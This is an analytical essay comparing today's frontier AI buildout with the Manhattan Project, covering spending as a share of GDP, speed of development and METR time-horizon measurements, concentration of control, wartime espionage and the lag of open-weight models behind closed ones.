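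The middle row is the fairest comparison for most purposes, because it compares one year of AI spending with one year of the bomb programme and adjusts for the growth of the economy. The share of GDP that the United States is spending on AI is between two and four and a half times the share it spent on the bomb in 1944.

The other two rows compare a single year of AI spending with the whole bomb programme, which makes AI look smaller than comparing the two totals would. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment since 2022 will reach $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026, about seven and a half times $240 billion, though its estimate appears to be worldwide. If Van Nieuwerburgh's projection came true, eight years of building would cost the equivalent of 29% of one year's American GDP, nearly 39 times the bomb programme's 0.75%.

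The closest match in the Manhattan Project to the cost of one AI training run is the cost of running the plants long enough to fuel one bomb. Ord divides $291 million of operating costs by the roughly three uranium bombs' worth of fuel that the plants could have made by the end of 1945, and gets $97 million a bomb. That is about $2 billion at today's consumer prices, or $13 billion when scaled to the same share of today's GDP. Companies rarely publish what a training run costs, and estimates are rough. Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption* puts the hardware and power for training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars, if not billions.

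A $1 billion training run would therefore cost about half as much as the fuel for one uranium bomb by the first conversion, and about a thirteenth as much by the second. The comparison works only if the $1 billion includes a fair share of the price of the chips. A company can reuse the chips for the next run, just as Oak Ridge could use its plants to make fuel for another bomb.

### Where the comparison breaks down

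The four companies' $730 billion includes data centres in Europe and Asia, but the table divides it by an American cost and, in two of the rows, by American GDP. Goldman Sachs' figure for the United States avoids this mismatch. Goldman Sachs also puts worldwide AI investment at 0.9% of world GDP, but that isn't comparable with the bomb programme's 0.4%, because the programme would have been a smaller share of world output in 1944. Even within the United States, AI investment's share of GDP overstates how much American labour and factory capacity it uses, because it includes spending on imports, and American companies import much of their AI hardware.

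The comparison is also uneven because Ord's total for the bomb includes researchers' salaries, electricity and other running costs, while AI companies' capital expenditure leaves them out. Comparing capital expenditure with construction alone would remove about a third of the bomb programme's cost and raise the first and third rows of the table by half. The four companies' spending would then equal about four and a half Manhattan Projects a year by share of GDP, instead of three.

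General cloud capacity, by contrast, could make the $581 billion too high as a measure of AI spending. The same companies store files, host websites and run other firms' software, and a data centre can switch between that work and AI. Goldman Sachs excludes ordinary business only by assuming that spending on it stayed at its 2022 level. If that spending grew, the $581 billion includes some of it. Company accounts also do not separate the cost of training models from the cost of serving customers.

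The most important difference is that the companies expect to get their money back, whereas Oak Ridge and Hanford had no sales. Amazon's cloud business took in $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 39% more than a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a *Financial Times* report. If AI pays for itself, its net cost could be zero or less, and "several Manhattan Projects a year" would describe the money investors have put at risk rather than the money used up. The bomb programme's plants went on making bomb fuel after the war, so charging their whole cost to the bombs of 1945 overstates what those bombs cost.

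It is unclear whether AI will pay for itself. CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* reports Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that the industry would need about $3.7 trillion of revenue a year by 2032 to earn the return investors expect. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $100 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow by roughly 80% a year until then. AI chips also go out of date quickly, so a company that waits too long for customers may be unable to rent out its equipment.

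AI is already a heavier financial burden on the companies paying for it than the bomb was on the American government. The bomb programme took well under 1% of the war budget. Van Nieuwerburgh expects that in 2026, for the first time, capital expenditure at five companies (the four above and Oracle) will exceed the cash their businesses bring in. In the third quarter, Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. The companies increasingly rely on borrowing and on outside investors, who can refuse to fund them, whereas the government would keep paying Groves as long as it wanted the bomb.

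### Two slips in the arithmetic

The Manhattan Project's cost can be converted in many ways, so mistakes are easy to miss. Smith's *AI Datacenter Spend Hits 5-7 Manhattan Projects Yearly at $250-300B* repeats a claim by a technology analyst who posts as @kimmonismus. The article, which is labelled "AI-Generated", puts data-centre spending at $250 billion to $300 billion a year and the Manhattan Project at $25 billion to $30 billion in today's dollars. Dividing the lowest spending by the highest cost gives 8.3 Manhattan Projects a year, and dividing the highest by the lowest gives 12, so the 5 to 7 in the title is too low. The article also describes the ratio as 10 to 1, shortly after giving the 5 to 7 figure.

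For that spending to be 5 to 7 times the cost of the Manhattan Project, the project would have to have cost between $43 billion and $50 billion. The spending figure is also far too low for 2026, when four companies alone plan to spend more than $700 billion. As a share of GDP, their spending is 5.7 times the Manhattan Project's in its peak year, but this match is a coincidence. It doesn't support the claim, which adjusted for consumer prices and covered the whole project.

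The other slip is in Ord's report, which is otherwise careful with numbers. It gives the bomb programme's peak spending as about a two-thousandth of GDP (0.05%) in one place and as 0.4% in another. The larger figure fits the report's other numbers. If $1.83 billion was 0.75% of a year's GDP, then GDP was about $244 billion, and the $939 million spent in 1944 was just under 0.4% of it.

A two-thousandth of that GDP is $122 million. The Manhattan Project spent $78 million in an average month of 1944, so $122 million is a plausible amount for its busiest month. Ord probably divided one month's spending by a whole year's GDP. With the smaller figure, the share of GDP Americans are investing in AI would be 36 times the share they invested in the bomb at its peak, compared with 4.5 times on Goldman Sachs' numbers.

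### Early guesses at the bomb's cost

The first estimates of what a bomb would cost were open to much larger errors, because they required multiplying two numbers that nobody knew, the amount of uranium a bomb needed and the amount of plant needed to separate it. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a physicist in Paris, published an estimate that a bomb would need 44 tons of uranium, or 13 tons with a casing that reflected neutrons back inside. Nine months later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, estimated that a pound or two would be enough if the uranium was fairly pure uranium-235.

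The Manhattan Project never took more than about 0.4% of US GDP and 0.2% of the workforce, and its sites covered 0.02% of the country's land. In 1939 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had thought that making an atomic bomb would require turning the whole United States into a huge factory, and he joked that he had been right when he later saw the scale of the project.

The British greatly underestimated the cost. In July 1941, their MAUD committee estimated that a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American uranium plants cost at least $870 million, more than 40 times as much. MAUD also estimated that running the plant would cost $1.4 million per bomb. Ord's figure is $97 million, about 70 times as much.

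Part of the error came from the size of the bomb, since MAUD assumed 10 kilograms of uranium-235 and the Hiroshima bomb contained about five times as much. By the end of the war the American plants could fuel a bomb every two months. Per kilogram of uranium-235, both of MAUD's estimates were too low by a factor of about 14. The Americans also paid for several separation methods at once, but that explains only some of the difference, because the gaseous diffusion plant alone cost about 23 times MAUD's estimate to build.

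The Manhattan Project's leaders had little idea of its final cost even after work had started. On 16 December 1942 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American wartime research, told Roosevelt that the bomb would cost about $400 million, which he called "a serious figure". The project had spent most of that by the end of 1943 and passed it early in 1944, before its most expensive months. The final cost was nearly five times Bush's estimate, but he and Roosevelt did not have to defend the increase in public because they had kept the budget from Congress.

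## How fast

Pace can mean the time from a discovery to a finished device, the rate at which a project gathers people, money and facilities, or the rate at which its results improve. The bomb programme started slowly, then expanded faster than AI companies have. It produced nothing the Army could use until the last weeks of the war, while AI companies have had something to show or sell at nearly every stage.

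### From fission to the bomb

Ord counts 6.5 years between the discovery of fission and a working bomb, and divides them by how committed the government was. He says it had no serious involvement for about half a year, though closer to nine months passed between the news of fission in January 1939 and the first meeting of Roosevelt's committee. The government then made a minor commitment for three years, spending about $15 million, and a major one for three years from Groves's appointment in September 1942, spending more than a hundred times as much.

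Scientists made essential discoveries while spending was still low. In July 1939 Szilard worked out that a lattice of uranium lumps inside a material that slows neutrons would sustain a chain reaction much better than an even mixture. In early 1941 a team under the chemist Glenn Seaborg isolated plutonium. Groves had both results before he started, so the claim that the bomb took three years leaves out this earlier work.

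The Americans also lost time. For two years they considered only bombs that used slow neutrons, which uranium absorbs more readily. Such a bomb would fizzle, because the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had reacted. The British had seen by early 1940 that a bomb needed fast neutrons, and their MAUD report described one that could work. The report was still in Briggs's files when Oliphant told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results in person, and the two men lobbied Washington for a bigger effort. Szilard later joked that Oliphant deserved a congressional medal for meddling foreigners.

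Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb during the war without British help. Groves called British assistance "helpful but not vital", but he also wrote that without British interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima.

Oliphant's visit did not end the delay by itself, since about another year passed before Groves's appointment. Ord thinks single individuals may have moved the date of the bomb by a year or more. If so, the 6.5 years partly reflect who chaired a committee and are a poor guide to how long the work had to take.

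### When the AI clock starts

The discovery of fission is a natural point from which to time the bomb's development, though counting from 1933, when Szilard thought of a chain reaction, gives nearly twelve years. AI has several possible starting points, and none obviously matches the discovery of fission.

| Start | What happened | 6.5 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2012 | A neural network from the University of Toronto beat its rivals by a wide margin at recognising objects in photographs | Spring 2019 |
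| June 2017 | Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models | December 2023 |
| May 2020 | OpenAI described GPT-3, a far larger language model that could pick up many tasks from a few examples | November 2026 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT | May 2029 |

The earliest and latest answers are ten years apart. By the bomb's timetable, AI at the end of 2026 is more than seven years late, due about now, or has over two years left, depending on the answer.

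The 2012 result is probably the closest match for the discovery of fission, because it changed what specialists thought was possible before most other people had noticed. ChatGPT's release is a better match for September 1942, since the largest spending came after it. The bomb took three years from September 1942, so the matching date for AI would be November 2025. Adding 6.5 years to ChatGPT's release would count the slow years between fission and September 1942 but leave out the matching years for AI, between the 2012 result and ChatGPT.

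### Why AI has no finish line

The bomb's completion can be dated to the test on 16 July 1945 or to the attack on Hiroshima three weeks later. Everyone watching the test could tell whether the device had worked.

Nobody has a test like that for AGI. A common definition requires an AI to match people at nearly all intellectual tasks, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines AGI as the level at which AI outperforms people on most tasks. AI could reach those two levels years apart, because models are much better at some kinds of work than others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page by the AI-testing non-profit METR, forecasts that the length of task a model can handle will vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. People also disagree about whether the AI has to match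 an average person or an expert, and how reliably.

Some companies set narrower goals than AGI. OpenAI aims to have a model that can advance AI research by March 2028. That goal is easier to check than AGI, but reaching it would not end the work. The Manhattan Project had to produce a bomb before the war ended, whereas AI companies have no date after which the result stops mattering.

### Building up

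The Manhattan Project grew quickly once the government committed to it. According to Hewlett and Anderson's monthly figures, which a reader posted beneath Wellerstein's article, the Manhattan District spent $0.9 million in December 1942, $2 million in January 1943 and $68 million that November. Monthly spending doubled about every two months between January and November, and peaked at $111 million in August 1944.

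The capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft grew by 84% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, a rate that doubles it in a little under 14 months. The Manhattan Project grew faster, which is easier from a tiny base, but the companies are adding more spending. They spent about $96 billion more in that quarter than in the same quarter of 2025, and that increase is about three quarters of what the Manhattan Project's peak year would cost today at the same share of GDP.

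Construction times for the two efforts are closer than one might expect. At Oak Ridge and Hanford, the construction workforce peaked after about a year. Oak Ridge's test reactor started up nine months after builders broke ground, and Hanford's first full-size reactor took about a year. The thermal diffusion plant, which used simple equipment, began working after about ten weeks, while still only partly built. The gaseous diffusion plant was much slower, taking more than a year to start enriching uranium, and builders were still completing it in the summer of 1945.

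Berg and Ho note that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its Colossus data centre in just over four months. That is less than half the time it took to build the Hanford reactor. People in the industry usually consider 16 months very impressive for such a project, though that is longer than the reactor took.

xAI had a much easier job than Hanford's builders. It started with an empty factory in Memphis and filled it with chips that Nvidia already sold. DuPont had to build a new kind of machine in a desert, along with housing for the workers. It designed the first Hanford reactor to produce 250 million watts, when Fermi's pile in Chicago had never produced more than about 200.

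Electricity may slow AI companies down more than buildings do. Berg and Ho cite an estimate, based on past projects, that power plants of more than three gigawatts take around five years to build. They expect government backing could shorten this considerably. Without it, a company that can fit out a data hall in four months may still wait years for enough power to run a much bigger one.

### Results that come in steps

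A uranium bomb needs a minimum mass of uranium, because in a smaller amount too many neutrons escape and the chain reaction dies out. Groves could measure progress by the grams leaving Oak Ridge, but the Army had no use for them until there was enough for a weapon. A language model, by contrast, is already worth paying for when it can do half of a programmer's tasks.

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs each model on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. It measures how hard a task the model can do, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually takes much less than two hours to finish a task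 that takes a person that long.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the results for successive models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, managed tasks that took a person about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled roughly every four to five months.

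The 12-hour figure is very rough. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and left too few failures to show where its limit was. In May, METR added a warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable.

The estimated speed also depends on METR's methods. In January METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because its estimates of older models' time horizons went down and those of recent models went up. In March METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

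Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the gains between GPT-4 and o1 were in the easier range, so they look more impressive on METR's chart than they were. The rise from 40 minutes to several hours is not inflated in this way.

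Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that METR's measure, which is based on 50% success, doesn't measure reliability, which he considers the main problem with this kind of AI. METR also publishes time horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative.

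METR accepts much of the criticism about realism. Its tasks are tidier than most jobs because a program has to be able to score them. The people it times also know nothing about the project beforehand, which makes them more like new hires than experienced staff. These are good reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to replace someone for 12 hours, but they don't explain why the horizon keeps growing.

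METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

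Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a similar gap in data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the tasks that AI completes in real work are far shorter than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. At OpenAI, the length of real task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts predicted. Naam has little data from Anthropic, which has published less such data.

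Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests, known as benchmarks, into a single number, so it depends less on any one set of tasks than METR's chart does. In the spring it showed less dramatic progress than METR's chart. Marcus cites a graph by Naam in which Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that had reached the limit of METR's tasks, was close to the index's existing trend.

Newer results suggest that progress has sped up, at least at Anthropic. METR investigated the company for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the change to AI helping with the research.

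The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this result depends on which models are included. With public models alone, the scores could reflect a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, but few outsiders can test them, and the published report is heavily redacted.

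AI is improving quickly at work that a computer can check, and the pace may be increasing. Progress on messier work is slower and much less well measured. Even if scores made a one-off jump, AI's development would still be very different from the bomb's, because people were using earlier models while the next ones were in training.

### Who saw it coming

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, said in a lecture that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Szilard, then a refugee in London, read about it in a newspaper and was annoyed. By his own account, he was crossing a street, perhaps the same day or a few days later, when he realised that an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. He patented the idea and transferred the patent to the British Navy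 to keep it secret.

People who worry about advanced AI often tell this story. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses it to argue that nobody should rely on experts who say a breakthrough is far away. Ord draws the more limited lesson that a prominent expert's dismissal is much weaker evidence against a technology than people tend to assume.

Rutherford was less wrong than the story suggests. Physicists in 1933 had no way to get useful power from atoms, and Szilard knew of no element that would behave as his idea required, nor would he for more than five years. Some evidence also suggests that Rutherford privately took atomic weapons seriously and wanted to discourage people from working on them. Even if so, as Ord says, his public statements were no better as a guide.

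Experts also failed to recognise fission when they caused it. Fermi's team split uranium in 1934 and thought they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might be breaking apart, but she offered no proof and had little influence. Within about a week of the news of fission, however, Fermi, Oppenheimer and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie had each realised that a chain reaction might be possible.

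By Szilard's account, Fermi still thought in 1939 that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, with a chance of about 10%. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions, including keeping the research secret. Ord noticed the same confusion over the word "conservative" at a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, where AI developers applied it to assuming slow progress and safety researchers to assuming fast progress.

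Fermi's doubt differed from Rutherford's dismissal, because a 10% chance of an atomic bomb is a good reason to find out more. Less than four years later, Fermi was running the first reactor. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within a few years is a sceptic in the same sense as Fermi, and can consistently support preparing for it.

Doubters have also been right many times, which complicates the inference. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion power within two decades, but seventy years later no fusion plant supplies a grid. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the field was promising far too much, and he was right about Simon's timetable. During the war, Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion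 might set off a reaction that burned up the atmosphere. His colleagues' calculations, and then the test in New Mexico, showed that it would not.

Rutherford is a famous example because he was wrong. Counting only such cases makes experts look far worse at forecasting than they are. A fair estimate would need a list of all the breakthroughs that experts dismissed, including those that never came. His case is therefore a reason to keep an open mind when an expert confidently says "never", but it is not evidence that a breakthrough is coming.

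AI forecasters today guess both too low and too high, and they discover their errors much sooner. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. Naam's data suggest that forecasts for real research work have been too high.

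Neither Rutherford nor anyone else before 1939 could have watched atomic power improve slightly every few months, whereas AI researchers can correct a bad forecast when the next model comes out. They can do this only for abilities that somebody is measuring, so surprises are most likely in the open-ended work that METR has only begun to test.

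## Who controlled the work, and how long others took to follow

One government ran the bomb programme and hid it from nearly everyone, while several companies make frontier AI and compete in public. How much more concentrated the bomb programme was depends on whether we compare who decides, who pays, where the work happens or who holds the knowledge. Concentration also affects how quickly others catch up, because a rival needs both the knowledge and the means to use it.

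### Who decides

Roosevelt let very few people make decisions about the bomb. When Bush showed him the British MAUD report, Roosevelt assigned nuclear policy to a small committee of senior officials, and Bush told the scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. According to Wellerstein, fewer than a dozen people had a say in wartime policy on the bomb. Groves ran the work under them. From September 1942 he had AA-1 priority, which put his orders for scarce materials ahead of most others. He could also overrule his contractors, as when he lengthened DuPont's working week at Hanford.

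Nobody has that position in AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their rivals each choose what to train and when to release it. In March 2026 someone asked Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, whether OpenAI's contracts would require it to give the Defense Department access to an AGI. According to the discussion site SoylentNews, she answered "No" and added, "We control which models we deploy."

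The American government has more influence than that answer suggests. Around the same time, the Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The act lets the president make firms accept government contracts for goods he considers critical. In late September, President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord on safety controls. Days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The force told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

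The companies have promised to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to the Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). They want an independent committee to start checking their compliance by 31 January 2027. Trump calls the accord morally binding, a much weaker form of control than Groves's power to give contractors orders.

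The government may already have a say in who uses some models. Tech Trenches' blog post *Amodei and Altman Got the AI Gate They Wanted* claims that in June officials individually approved the roughly twenty organisations that first received OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Even if that is right, companies can avoid such controls by publishing their models' weights. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary reviews cover certain closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, but reportedly not open ones.

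Some critics judge the whole comparison by the state's role. *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, an October 2026 opinion column in Mint, calls the two projects "polar opposites" because the government started and oversaw the bomb, whereas private companies started, funded and built AI without oversight. A December 2025 commentary in the South China Morning Post makes a similar point about federal AI policy. It concedes that private contractors such as Chrysler and DuPont worked on the bomb, but argues that the American state was a sovereign owner then and is a "mere tenant" now.

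This description is fair about who was in charge but less accurate about how the two efforts began. Refugee scientists had to lobby Roosevelt to take the bomb seriously, and his first committee then neglected it. The state also funded and largely directed early AI research, according to the *Fortune* article that SoylentNews quotes. Most members of Congress did not know about the bomb, which weakens the contrast Mint's column draws between AI companies and a government "representing the people".

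The two cases look more alike in how few people can make a grave decision. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of AI companies with American presidents, who can order a nuclear attack on their own authority. A company head can likewise decide alone to release a model that might harm millions of people, though the harm would come later, when people misused it. Gibbons thinks the nuclear analogy is useful where it draws attention to this danger. She notes that members of Congress have proposed limits on a president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and that most Americans are uncomfortable with one person having that power.

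Her comparison is with today's nuclear arsenal, but it also fits the small circle around Roosevelt during the Manhattan Project. Company heads answer to boards and investors, though this can be a weak check. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but he won his job back.

When companies compete, any one of them can release a dangerous model, but keeping such a model out of the world requires every company capable of making one to hold back. In 1945 one small group could have made either decision alone. Altman heads one of the few companies that can make the strongest models. In October 2026 he rejected the idea of giving a few companies, or a single laboratory, near-exclusive control of such models for the sake of safety, according to ynet's Hebrew report *דברים רעים יקרו, צריך להשלים עם זה*.

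### Money, sites and supplies

Roosevelt paid for the early research out of discretionary funds, so Congress did not have to vote on it. Vannevar Bush had told him that defending the project before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous" to secrecy. Members of Congress still noticed that something was using up scarce workers and materials. Officials rebuffed those who asked, including Harry Truman, then a senator. Albert Engel, a congressman from Michigan, threatened to raise the matter on the House floor but backed down. Officials eventually told a small group of politicians about the project so that they could approve further funding requests and keep their colleagues quiet.

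The main actors, investment and intellectual property in AI are private, so Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, thought governments had already lost the chance to monopolise it. Private funding also makes some information public, because companies, unlike Groves, have shareholders to inform. Listed companies have to report their capital expenditure every quarter, and Anthropic had to disclose its headcount when it filed to sell shares.

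The government's bomb-fuel plants were mostly at two sites, while AI companies train models in data centres in many places. But they depend on a few chip suppliers, above all Nvidia and TSMC. A shortage at TSMC would affect nearly all the leading developers at once.

The closest wartime parallel to advanced chips is uranium. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore, which especially hindered the Soviet Union. Ord doubts they could have kept that advantage for long, because low-grade ore is plentiful. Similarly, a developer that cannot buy the best chips can use more of the weaker ones and pay for more electricity.

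### Who holds the knowledge

Most of the Manhattan Project's workers did not know what they were helping to make. Scientists knew more, so secrecy among them depended on controlling what they published. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor, and officials later systematically blocked important atomic papers. But Soviet scientists realised that the Americans must be working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists and chemists disappeared from the journals.

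Scientists had already published several important results, but these helped rivals less than one might expect. In 1940 a Soviet team reported in *Physical Review*, an American journal, how well graphite slowed neutrons. The German programme had measured this wrongly and never discovered its mistake. It relied instead on heavy water, whose supply the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

AI developers also publish research, including the 2017 transformer paper, but a downloadable model gives away far more than a paper does. A rival has to notice a paper, understand it and build something with it, but anyone with suitable hardware can run a published model without knowing how its developer trained it.

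### What the spies obtained

Soviet intelligence learned a great deal about the bomb. In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme, noted that his latest batch of documents contained about 3,000 pages. The table lists Ord's dates for some of the leaks beside the dates of the work.

| What Soviet intelligence learned | When | When the British or Americans had it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary of the MAUD report | September 1941 | July 1941 | About two months |
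| Reactors can run on natural uranium | March 1943 | December 1942, when Fermi's pile worked | About three months |
| Reactors make plutonium, which can fuel a bomb | March 1943 | Early 1941, when Seaborg's team isolated plutonium | About two years |
| A very detailed description of the implosion bomb | October 1945 | July 1945, when the test succeeded | About three months |

These gaps fit Ord's estimate that key ideas leaked roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. The gaps would be longer if counted from the first idea rather than its confirmation. In July 1939, for example, Szilard thought of the lattice that made natural uranium usable in a reactor, nearly four years before the Soviet programme learned that such a reactor was possible.

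Some of the dates are also uncertain. Elsewhere in his report, Ord says that Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the implosion bomb in October 1944, but the first entry on implosion in his table of leaks is dated five months later. If the earlier date is right, this secret leaked before the bomb had worked.

Ord cites common estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes estimates two, mainly because the Soviet programme learned about the plutonium route from spies in March 1943. Without them, it would have learned about the route in August 1945 from the Smyth Report, an official account that Groves commissioned to separate what scientists could discuss from what they had to keep secret. The first version of the report mentioned reactor poisoning, a build-up of by-products that absorb neutrons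 and can stop the reactor. The government removed that sentence from the second version, but Soviet readers compared the two line by line and noticed the deletion.

One of the most valuable secrets was that a bomb was possible. Ord compares a government deciding whether to pursue one to a bidder in an auction where every bidder pays but only those who bid enough get anything. Knowing that a bomb could work removed much of the risk, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme after Hiroshima. AI companies reveal the same kind of information whenever they release a model that can do something new.

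Ord infers that an AI team with security as good as Los Alamos's would still have rivals close behind it. The team might not have time for safety work after making a powerful model, so he thinks it should do that work from the start. He acknowledges that Soviet spying may have succeeded for unusual reasons. The Soviet Union had built its spy networks before the war, and many of its spies sympathised with communism and saw the country as an ally against Germany. Money rarely persuaded them, and offers of payment disgusted some. Ord still expects spying to work well in future, partly because a belief in open technology could motivate people in a similar way.

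### How far behind the followers were

Follower lag is how long the next maker of a technology takes to match the first. The United States exploded its first fission bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The Soviet Union therefore took four years to follow and China took 19. If spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, it would otherwise have had its bomb in 1950 or 1951.

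For AI, the most widely measured lag is between closed models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. This lag and the Soviet Union's four years measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that AI is about twelve times faster to copy.

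The bomb dates record when each country first had a working weapon. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that getting a first weapon mattered so much because even an old, crude bomb changes a country's position in the world, while the value of AI rises continuously. The four-month lag in AI is therefore an average over many levels of ability, none of which matters as much as getting the bomb.

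The post *How far behind are open models* describes one way to measure such a lag. The lag is the time from when a closed model first reaches a given test score until an open model reaches it. The average leaves out scores that no open model has reached yet, so it shows the age of the closed models that open ones now match, but not how long open models will need to match today's best.

A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability. Epoch AI's average gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Using another index, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 in June, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model scored 60.

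The measured lag depends even more on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably a better guide. They may overstate the lag, though, because testers often run open models through outside providers whose faults can lower the scores.

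Estimates for cyber skills fall in between. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on narrow tasks and seven on longer simulated attacks. CAISI, its American counterpart, still judged the model significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that a newer version, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

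The lag has also changed over time. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, an open model released in January 2025, followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, by about four months. On the tests used in *How far behind are open models*, the lag was shortest around then and has grown since. These estimates exclude unreleased models, so open developers may be further behind companies' best internal work.

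The closest equivalent for the bomb would be the average lag across several nuclear technologies. The United States tested its first fusion bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union followed in 1953, or in 1955 counting only bombs that got most of their power from fusion. This lag of one to three years was shorter than the lag for fission. The Soviet Union already had the plants and a trained workforce. AI developers are in a similar position, because they can train the next model with many of the same chips and staff.

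Followers also need different things to catch up. The Soviet Union had a very detailed description of the implosion bomb in October 1945 but took nearly four more years to produce its own, because it had to find uranium and build reactors. AI models are software that companies want many people to use. A user who downloads an open model gets its abilities without training anything, and a thief who copied a closed model's weights would need only enough chips to run it. The best open developers lag by an average of four months, which most countries and companies could not match if they had to train a model themselves.

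### Could a small project stay secret?

The Manhattan Project hired about half a million people and stayed secret from most of Congress and the public until Hiroshima, but it failed to keep its secrets from Stalin. The Axis powers learned little, though Wellerstein attributes this largely to their weak intelligence work in the United States, since they missed many prominent leaks. This mixed record makes the project a poor example for the claim that a project needing many workers cannot stay secret, which people sometimes make when arguing that an AI project might stay secret because it needs few.

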